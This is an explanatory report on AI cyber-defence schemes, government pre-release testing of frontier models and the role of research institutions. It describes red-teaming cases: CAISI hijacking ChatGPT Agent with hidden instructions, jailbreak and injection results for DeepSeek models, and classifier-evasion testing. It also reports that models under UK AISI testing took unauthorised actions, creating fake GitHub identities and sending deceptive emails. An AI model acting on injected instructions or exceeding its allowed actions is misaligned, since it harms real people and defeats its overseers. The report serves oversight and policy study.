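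Past experience supports the concern about capacity. Use of CISA's automated system for threat indicators had collapsed by 2022, when the agency had more staff than it has now. The Treasury's leadership is another difficulty, because researchers know CISA well and have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC. The Treasury may have been chosen because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but experts said the department lacked the expertise to manage the work.

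CISA replies that it helps run Gold Eagle and that the clearinghouse supplements private efforts rather than replacing them. Officials can also point to Log4j, a logging tool used in many commercial products. After attackers began exploiting a flaw in it in 2021, CISA and industry spent months finding and fixing the affected software, because few companies had recorded which open-source code their products contained. CISA has contacts in every critical sector, so it can warn users that a maintainer does not know about.

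The government may also know from intelligence which industries foreign hackers are preparing to attack. It could then tell maintainers which flaws to fix first and advise operators who cannot patch old industrial equipment. Lorenc expects most finders to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw "needs national coordination". That job would be narrower than the one President Trump's order describes, but perhaps more realistic for an agency with CISA's staff.

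Even this job depends on companies reporting flaws. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may hesitate, particularly when no fix exists, because the government has said little about how it will protect those who report.

### Private and state schemes

The private schemes differ mainly in whether they provide a model, coordinate reports or supply fixes. The state programme and a pilot that OpenAI runs with a non-profit are meant to help organisations that could not easily join the other schemes.

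| Scheme | Who leads it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Gives selected organisations a powerful model for finding flaws |
| Daybreak | OpenAI | Gives defenders wider access to OpenAI's cyber tools |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Helps open-source projects find and handle flaws |
| Athena | Chainguard | Coordinates flaws in open-source software |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Repairs open-source code for paying companies |
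| Open Secure AI Alliance | An alliance | Provides AI tools for finding flaws and managing patches, including in AI agents |
| AI Cyber Defense Program | State of California | Protects state systems and critical infrastructure |
| AI Cyber Defense Pilot | Center for Internet Security and OpenAI | Tests how AI can help local governments and infrastructure operators |

These schemes share some members. Anthropic and Microsoft support Akrites, while Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase have joined Athena. According to Cybersecurity Dive, both Akrites and Athena involve participants in Glasswing and Daybreak. Shared members could pass information between schemes if the rules of each allow it.

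Having several clearinghouses can bring back the duplicate reports that pooling was meant to prevent. If each lab in the earlier example reported to a different clearinghouse, each clearinghouse would receive 100 reports with no duplicates among them, and maintainers would still receive all 300. Lorenc hopes the clearinghouses will cooperate and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". They would need to agree on that order before an urgent flaw appears, and also on who may break an embargo when someone believes attacks have begun. Chainguard's part in the PHP disclosure suggests that the embargo rule will be harder to agree on.

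OpenAI plans to use Daybreak to offer its GPT-6 Astra model with looser cyber safeguards, because the public version refuses advanced requests. The public version also refuses such requests from honest maintainers who have not joined Daybreak, so an open-source volunteer might receive a flaw report produced with the model but be unable to use the model to check it.

Governor Gavin Newsom announced California's programme on 10 August. The state intends it to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to incidents. New York's financial regulator has instead recommended that the companies it supervises review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. It has not proposed a service to do this for them, so a small company would have to buy help or rely on one of the other schemes.

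### The August letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations published an open letter calling for a global surge in AI-powered cyber defence. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Mastercard, Visa and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They argued that defenders have limited time to fix old weaknesses before AI-enabled attacks become more widespread and complex.

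The letter asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and raise its standards for the technology it buys and builds, including code written by AI. It asks security companies to test defences against frontier models and make AI tools accessible to infrastructure operators. It calls on governments to coordinate across borders, pay for protection where essential services lack money or staff, and impose consequences on attackers. It asks the labs to provide responsible access to models, along with funding, training and support, and to ensure that people can trace what autonomous agents do.

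The labs that signed the letter were partly asking themselves to act. But *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports no sums, deadlines or specific commitments by individual signatories. A lab could sign without changing its budget, and outsiders could not easily show that it had failed to do what it promised.

A week later, OpenAI took a more concrete step by announcing a pilot with the Center for Internet Security (2026). The center is a non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, through which state and local governments share security information. MS-ISAC lost its federal funding in 2025. Participating governments of different sizes and levels of experience will use OpenAI's technology to find, check and rank weaknesses and to help repair them. The two organisations promised to produce guidance and lessons for others, but did not say how many governments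 would take part or how long the pilot would last. A town with one part-time technician will also need someone to install the fixes after the pilot ends.

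## What do agencies see of a model before its release?

Before a lab shares a powerful new model with outside defenders, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, it may let government testers examine the model. In the United States, testers can get access through a lab's voluntary agreement with CAISI or through the framework for frontier models that President Trump ordered in June 2026. CAISI and its British counterpart have published enough to show how such tests work. The White House has not published the newer framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended briefings.

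### CAISI's agreements with five labs

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk, CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

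CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Labs often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, because testers can't easily tell whether a model could help with an attack if it refuses to. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials could, for example, compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

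In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers also worked with data from Anthropic's classifiers, the separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous material, while looking for ways around these programs. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

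CAISI shares its work with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. Evaluators from those agencies may join the tests. The labs use the findings to improve their products. The public learns only what CAISI or the lab decides to publish.

CAISI cannot demand a model or stop a release after a bad result. A lab that generally cooperates can still hold back a particular model, as Anthropic did when it kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's testers before release. eWeek points out that a review after release can still find problems, but too late for the lab to change the safeguards before launch. CAISI, in turn, does not have to examine every model that a lab offers.

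### What the tests have found

In December 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and UK AISI published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. The American team gave o1 40 public hacking exercises. o1 solved 18, while the best of the other models they tried solved 14. Such exercises make models easy to compare, but each tests a fairly narrow skill, and a real intruder has to combine many skills.

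UK AISI built a harder test for this purpose, a *cyber range* that imitates a company's network. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over this one. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

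Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes in 10 would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, with 95 percent confidence. An attacker can often try more than once, and at a true rate of 30 percent, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). The test network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A company with a good security team might have noticed the first failed attempt and blocked the next.

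Some tests lead directly to repairs. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought their other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

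CAISI has been freer to publish when it tests foreign models. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them and had no commercial secrets to protect in its report.

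When testers find no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats a model's safeguards on many subjects, they provide useful evidence that one is hard to find, but somebody else may still find one. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the models launched in June 2026, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Quartz reports this claim, and also that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models within days. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

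The tests can also cause harm. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that during UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safety classifiers. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. It is now building new network controls and live monitoring. CAISI also tests models without their usual safeguards, so it needs similar protection.

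### What makes a model a covered frontier model?

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 created a second route for agencies to see a model before its release. CAISI's work extends to subjects such as chemistry, but the order's threshold concerns only a model's advanced cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing toxins would presumably fall below it.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests with a score or other threshold for the NSA's director to use in deciding whether a model is covered. A lab can ask for a decision while it is still developing the model. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a lab might learn that its model is covered without learning which test it passed or by how much.

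A lab may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) makes this access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The rules matter to a lab because an official with access to an unreleased model could leak it or pass its methods to a competitor.

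The lab and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model. A bank might therefore want to be a partner, but the order contains no criteria it could use to check whether it qualifies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a partner.

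Trump may have had little choice but to rule out mandatory licences. Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, calls a voluntary system "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress" in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. He sees no obvious basis in existing national security law for forcing a lab to submit a model.

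Only part of the process is voluntary, though. Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute, argued that labs cannot refuse the label, although they can refuse to give access, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The NSA applies the label using a test that the lab cannot see, and the lab has no formal way to contest the test or its result. The label has no legal consequence under the order, so a lab could release a covered model without waiting. But customers and other agencies might treat the model differently if they heard about the label.

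### A calendar for the 30 days

If a lab plans to give a covered model to its trusted partners on 1 March 2027, government access could begin 30 days earlier, on 30 January.

| Date | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Before 30 January | The lab asks the NSA whether the model is covered. The order sets no deadline for an answer |
| 30 January | Government access begins, if the lab allows the full 30 days |
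| 30 January to 28 February | Officials test the model, and the lab and the government settle any remaining questions about partners |
| 1 March | Trusted partners receive the model |
| 15 March | The public receives it, if the lab waits two weeks |

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often count them from the public release. In this example, officials would first see the model 44 days before the public. The two-week gap between the partner and public releases comes from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. The order doesn't require that gap or the full 30 days, so a lab that offered ten days could start giving officials access on 19 February. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises developers to consider whether their schedules should allow for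 the full 30 days.

If testers find something serious in late February, the order does not require the lab to postpone release, but officials could ask it to, and they could object to some of the partners. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This lets them test nearly the same model that customers will use, but it leaves the lab less time to retrain the model than an earlier test would.

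The lab itself might also have less access to the model. Axios' sources said the framework requires high-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the lab's own employees. If she is right, a lab that uses its newest model to write code would have to use it less, or not at all, for up to a month. That could lead some labs to offer a shorter period.

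A review just before release comes too late to prevent some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were partly running on a model that OpenAI had not released. Under the calendar above, a lab could use its model internally throughout the autumn of 2026 before any official had to see it at the end of January. CAISI's agreements are more flexible because testers can receive a model at several stages of its development.

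### Who has used the framework?

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but gave few other details. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that these labs and Meta had not seen the details of the finished version before officials briefed them on 4 August.

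OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the briefing, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement. Agreeing in August did not commit a company to submit any particular model, and there is no public list of the companies that have done so. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even say that it took place.

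GPT-6 Astra is the only model that a developer has publicly confirmed sending through the review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He called it a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). His comments are a good sign for relations between OpenAI and the administration, but outsiders can't tell from them how hard the officials tested Astra, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything. Astra was also an easy case, because OpenAI had already rated the model's cyber capabilities as critical. A disagreement between a lab and the NSA about the lab's model would test the framework better.

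Officials had intervened in earlier launches without the framework. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, so it may have changed the paperwork more than the tests.

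### Should the threshold be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Anyone who knew its contents could work out which hacking skills the NSA considers most dangerous and perhaps which systems it worries about. A lab that knew them could also train a model to stay just below the threshold without making it much safer. Semafor's *View* adds that the main value of early access is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private in any case. It accepts that keeping the whole process secret weakens confidence in it, since governments do not approve medicines or test cars in secret. But it points out that few people expect anyone to be able to certify an AI model as safe.

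These reasons are weaker for the rest of the framework. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but not the rules on how labs apply, how officials protect a model or how partners qualify. A White House official told Axios that the rules being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In that remark, the official stated a preference but did not explain what harm publishing the rules would do.

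De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise taken from export controls. For decades the government published the encryption strength or computing performance at which its rules applied, so companies could work out their obligations in advance, but it kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, she suggests a public measure of computing or capability, so that labs know when to expect a review, and secret tests for the review itself. The EU already publishes its criteria for classifying models, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes.

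Hacking ability is harder to express in one number than the length of an encryption key. A limit based on computing power would be easy to apply, but it would miss a small model trained specifically to find flaws. A public hacking test would be more relevant until labs began training their models on it. But either measure could be fairly rough if it were only a first screen, because the NSA would still use its own tests to decide.

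Secrecy about the rules is hardest on companies that were not briefed on them. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy strengthens the largest labs. A small developer cannot tell whether it should ask for a review, while OpenAI can ask the people who briefed it. Even if the developer saw the definition of which models are covered, it would not help much. According to Axios' sources, the definition covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and officials have not clearly defined either of the last two terms.

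The framework doesn't cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their makers avoid a delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The framework also excludes the Chinese open models that most worry US officials. A voluntary American review could hardly have covered those anyway, and CAISI can download and test them, as it did with DeepSeek's.

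Critics also disagree about what should replace the secret arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the government was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the reviews so that people can question them. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, has criticised the framework in connection with a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the lawsuit in September. A court might order the release of unclassified rules but is much less likely to order the release of the benchmark.

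Outsiders with security clearances could check the threshold without making it public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the government for money rather than on the AI labs. Several work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The centres would probably be better at finding technical errors than at challenging a decision their sponsor wanted.

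### Does CAISI have enough money and staff?

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. With that budget, it has to serve five labs, compare American models with foreign ones, and develop new tests as the old ones become too easy. Anthropic offered the members of Project Glasswing free use of Mythos Preview worth up to ten times CAISI's annual budget.

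CAISI has also lost staff and leaders. In April 2026 the government dismissed a new director within days of hiring him, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In May the Commerce Department presented CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. In June Trump gave the NSA the decisive role in reviewing frontier models, so labs may reasonably wonder which office to take most seriously.

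By August CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some think the connection could bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Without published evaluations, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had altered the results.

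More money would also help with a technical problem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. Older methods check only the outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. That takes much longer than marking the answers to 40 hacking exercises, and labs release new agents every few months.

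CAISI can get some of this work from companies. In October Scale, which prepares data for training and testing AI, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the centre. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of using a model in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such partnerships let a small agency use tests that it could not afford to develop alone. They can also create conflicts of interest. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, and agencies might use a benchmark like DualChem to judge Meta's models.

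## What do universities and public research centres contribute?

Universities and publicly funded research centres can offer independence from AI companies. A university, for example, could write a chemistry benchmark like DualChem without having an AI company as its largest shareholder. Universities and public centres can also keep shared records that competitors would not trust one another to keep, and they train many of the people whom labs and agencies hire. For most of this work, they need other organisations' models, computers and money.

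The US government pays for some of the training through CyberCorps, a scholarship programme. Students receive tuition and a stipend, and then must work for the government for about as many years as it funded them. Those who do not must repay the money. In 2025, hiring freezes and job cuts left some graduates without a government post, so agencies lost specialists whose degrees the government had paid for.

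### How a federally funded centre works

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) does long-term work that neither its sponsoring agency's staff nor an ordinary contractor could do as well. A university, a non-profit or a company runs it under contract. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which used to host VINCE, is an FFRDC, and so are 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. MITRE, a non-profit, runs several.

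These centres can see government secrets and companies' private data that most contractors cannot. In return, they all accept rules on conflicts of interest and competition like those the Software Engineering Institute follows.

The sponsor sets out the centre's purpose in an agreement that lasts up to five years, and controls which outside work the centre may accept. Before renewing the agreement, the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the centre. The staff will therefore struggle to start a project that the sponsor does not want to fund. Their jobs also depend on the sponsor's budget. In April 2025 MITRE announced 442 layoffs in Virginia after the government cancelled some of its contracts. The BRIDGE AI Act would let CISA borrow AI specialists from centres like these.

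### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its health-research counterpart. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source code without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, two Korean universities and Samsung Research, won the $4 million first prize.

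The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software used in infrastructure and health care. Most were new versions of old flaws, written so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. The systems then worked alone for about 143 hours (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). They could use the internet only to reach approved commercial models and the resources they needed to run, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025).

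| What a system could submit | Points | Value to a maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 | Proves that the flaw exists |
| A patch | 3 to 6 | Repairs it |
| A verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 | Helps to sort real warnings from false ones |
| A bundle linking these items for one flaw | −7 to 7 | Saves sorting if correct, wastes time if wrong |

Late submissions earned fewer points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score. The organisers wanted to reward work that would save maintainers time, and a simple count of reported flaws would not have done that.

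The labs supplied much of what the teams needed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in model credits for the final, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft gave cloud credits for the semifinal and helped advise the organisers and teams. About 94 percent of the teams' spending on models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Only one team used an open model it had adapted itself, because commercial models were cheaper and more predictable. The teams had to release their systems as open source, but most of them still work best with a paid account at a lab.

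The systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. They also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams patched 12.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with rewards for human researchers, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, even a judgement on whether a warning is valid. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and models in the final and, by DARPA's count, patched 54 flaws (43 planted and 11 real). That is about $6,600 per patched flaw, which is still cheap for a serious flaw, though it excludes the two years spent building the systems.

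A patch can also pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws to two simpler AI tools, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, running on models from the time of the competition. They kept the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, then had two experts read them. Of Claude Code's 53 remaining patches, 20 were wrong, as were 26 of the other tool's 57. Some of the wrong patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit without fixing the cause. The more accurate of the leading teams in the competition had error rates between 16 and 21 percent. Newer models probably do better, but a maintainer who relies only on automatic checks could still install a bad patch.

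Many of the paper's authors competed in the challenge or organised it, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the study. Even so, they attribute most of the winner's margin to other systems breaking down. One project, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have crashed two of the leading systems.

After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their tools on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trail of Bits, which came second, has worked with the health department on medical devices and has fixed many flaws. Theori, which came third, now sells its system to companies, but had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander said some organisations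 did not understand how the tool would work on their systems, and others could not get permission to use it.

Volunteers on small open-source projects need a system that runs cheaply on one computer, but the competition systems ran on large groups of rented machines and cost hundreds of dollars per challenge. Georgia Tech has started a project to make the competition systems easier to combine and reuse.

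### MITRE's shared records

MITRE's ATLAS is a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. It sorts techniques by the attacker's goal and includes defences and case studies. One technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. If a bank and its software supplier both use the catalogue's name for an attack, they can compare what they saw without first agreeing on terms.

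MITRE improves ATLAS through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a membership body for companies and non-profits. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and 20 new case studies from the latest phase of this work. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and users can filter out techniques that are still mostly theoretical.

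Sixteen companies contributed to that phase, including five banks, several security firms and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The new entries therefore probably reflect the experience of customers and security firms more than the labs' own records of misuse.

MITRE has a second scheme for such records. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), trusted contributors submit data on real AI incidents and receive other members' data with identities removed. MITRE compares the scheme to CVE, but CVE records are public, whereas academics who aren't contributors would not see the incident data.

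The CVE list of software flaws shows the risk of a neutral host depending on one main funder. MITRE runs the list under a contract with CISA, and hundreds of software makers and other organisations assign the numbers that identify the flaws. In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE's vice president Yosry Barsoum warned that the contract would expire the next day. MITRE said the website would stay up but that it would add no new flaws after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Barsoum expected damage to national databases, security products and the teams that respond to attacks.

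The software industry had a day's notice that it might lose its common way of naming flaws. At the last moment, CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months. CISA and MITRE explained the scare differently. In The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, Barsoum says CISA had "identified incremental funding" to continue the work. Hartman, then a senior CISA official, said in a statement that there had been "no funding issue", only a problem in administering the contract.

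Several members of the CVE board responded by setting up a foundation that could run the list with money from more than one source. That would make a sudden stop less likely, but each new funder could want a say in how the list works. The immediate danger passed in January 2026, when the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO Online article reproduced on longform.social. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that in September CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE records.

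Quality also depends on NIST, which in April 2026 stopped adding severity ratings and other details to all but the most severe flaws in its National Vulnerability Database. It has since asked outsiders how to modernise the database, according to ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’*. Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig told ITPro that this work still takes weeks, while exploitation takes hours.

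### How outsiders help NIST write guidance

NIST set up a consortium in 2023 to develop ways to measure and test AI, and more than 280 organisations joined. In May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from the title, and gave it six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security. Members include universities, non-profits and local governments, as well as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

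Members sign a research agreement that names every person who will take part. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* also limit members' public statements about the consortium to one approved paragraph. A member must send NIST the draft of any opinion piece for clearance before publishing it. These rules keep companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement. They could also make it harder for a university to tell outsiders that a large company had too much influence over a task group.

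People who have not joined can still take part in much of the drafting. For its "zero drafts", NIST asks the public which topics need a standard, publishes a short concept paper, collects comments and writes a full draft. After further rounds of comment, it gives the text to a private standards body and expects that body's members to change it again. In July 2026, NIST published a draft on what developers should disclose about their models and data. Comments become part of the public record, so readers can compare what a company asked for with what NIST wrote.

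NIST's security guidance grew out of a similar exchange. Participants at a workshop on AI and cybersecurity asked for practical instructions, and NIST responded by planning control overlays, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. An overlay adapts the government's general list of security controls to one kind of system. NIST plans five overlays, one each for AI developers, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and assistants built on language models. The overlay for developers would matter most to a frontier lab, because the project covers the protection of model weights.

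Anyone can join the online discussion of these overlays and send comments on drafts directly to the NIST staff who write them. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that people from government, industry and universities asked for consistent terms and stable guidance at another workshop in January 2026. NIST decides the final text. Open access does not give everyone the same influence, because a large company can assign somebody to follow every discussion, while a professor has to fit them around teaching.

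NIST renamed its overlays project in October because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the agency's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

### The national laboratories and the frontier labs

Scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories have information about nuclear weapons that a frontier lab's staff are not legally allowed to see. Anthropic needed some of that knowledge to distinguish dangerous questions about nuclear physics from students' homework questions. In August 2025, it described a solution it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories.

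Because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, the NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs that could be shared. Anthropic used the list to write several hundred artificial prompts and to build a classifier that screens conversations with Claude. In an early test, the classifier caught about 95 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic had generated the test prompts itself, and someone hiding a real weapons project may be harder to catch.

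In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. This meant trusting a public centre with a copy of the model's weights, whereas outside researchers usually rely on the lab for access. The following month, more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems.

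In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, under the Genesis Mission programme. Most of this work uses AI for science rather than testing the models' security. The department also contributes experts to the TRAINS Taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. NIST lists the member departments and agencies but not individual laboratories, so outsiders cannot easily tell which laboratories test which models. A laboratory that relies on a company's model for its research may also be slower to criticise it.

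### How dependence affects what researchers study

Companies built nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024, according to Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index Report*. Academic researchers can download an open model and examine its weights, but with a closed model they see only the answers, and the company can change the model during a study.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release, and both groups published little about what happens after release in risky areas such as medicine and finance. The study recommends giving outside researchers access to companies' records of how people use their products. Lack of data may not be the only reason for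 the gap, since a paper on a new testing method is also quicker to write than a study of how a hospital uses AI.

Public funding also exposes researchers to political pressure. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had removed mentions of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its research agreement with consortium members and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" in models. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American computer science, ended more than 1,500 grants that year. Trump then asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026. A doctoral student who needs five years of funding might reasonably choose a subject that neither a company nor the next administration is likely to stop funding.

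Researchers who do have access can lose it, because security research may require trying to get around a model's safeguards, which many labs' terms of use forbid. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who do such work in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in 2024, under which labs would not sue these researchers or close their accounts. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and other colleagues added a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected developer, because the same trick often works on several companies' models.

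Researchers already have some legal protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the computer fraud law. It is less clear whether this policy covers someone who tests a model for bias or deception, where no computer's security is at stake. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought other obstacles, such as terms of use, were holding researchers back.

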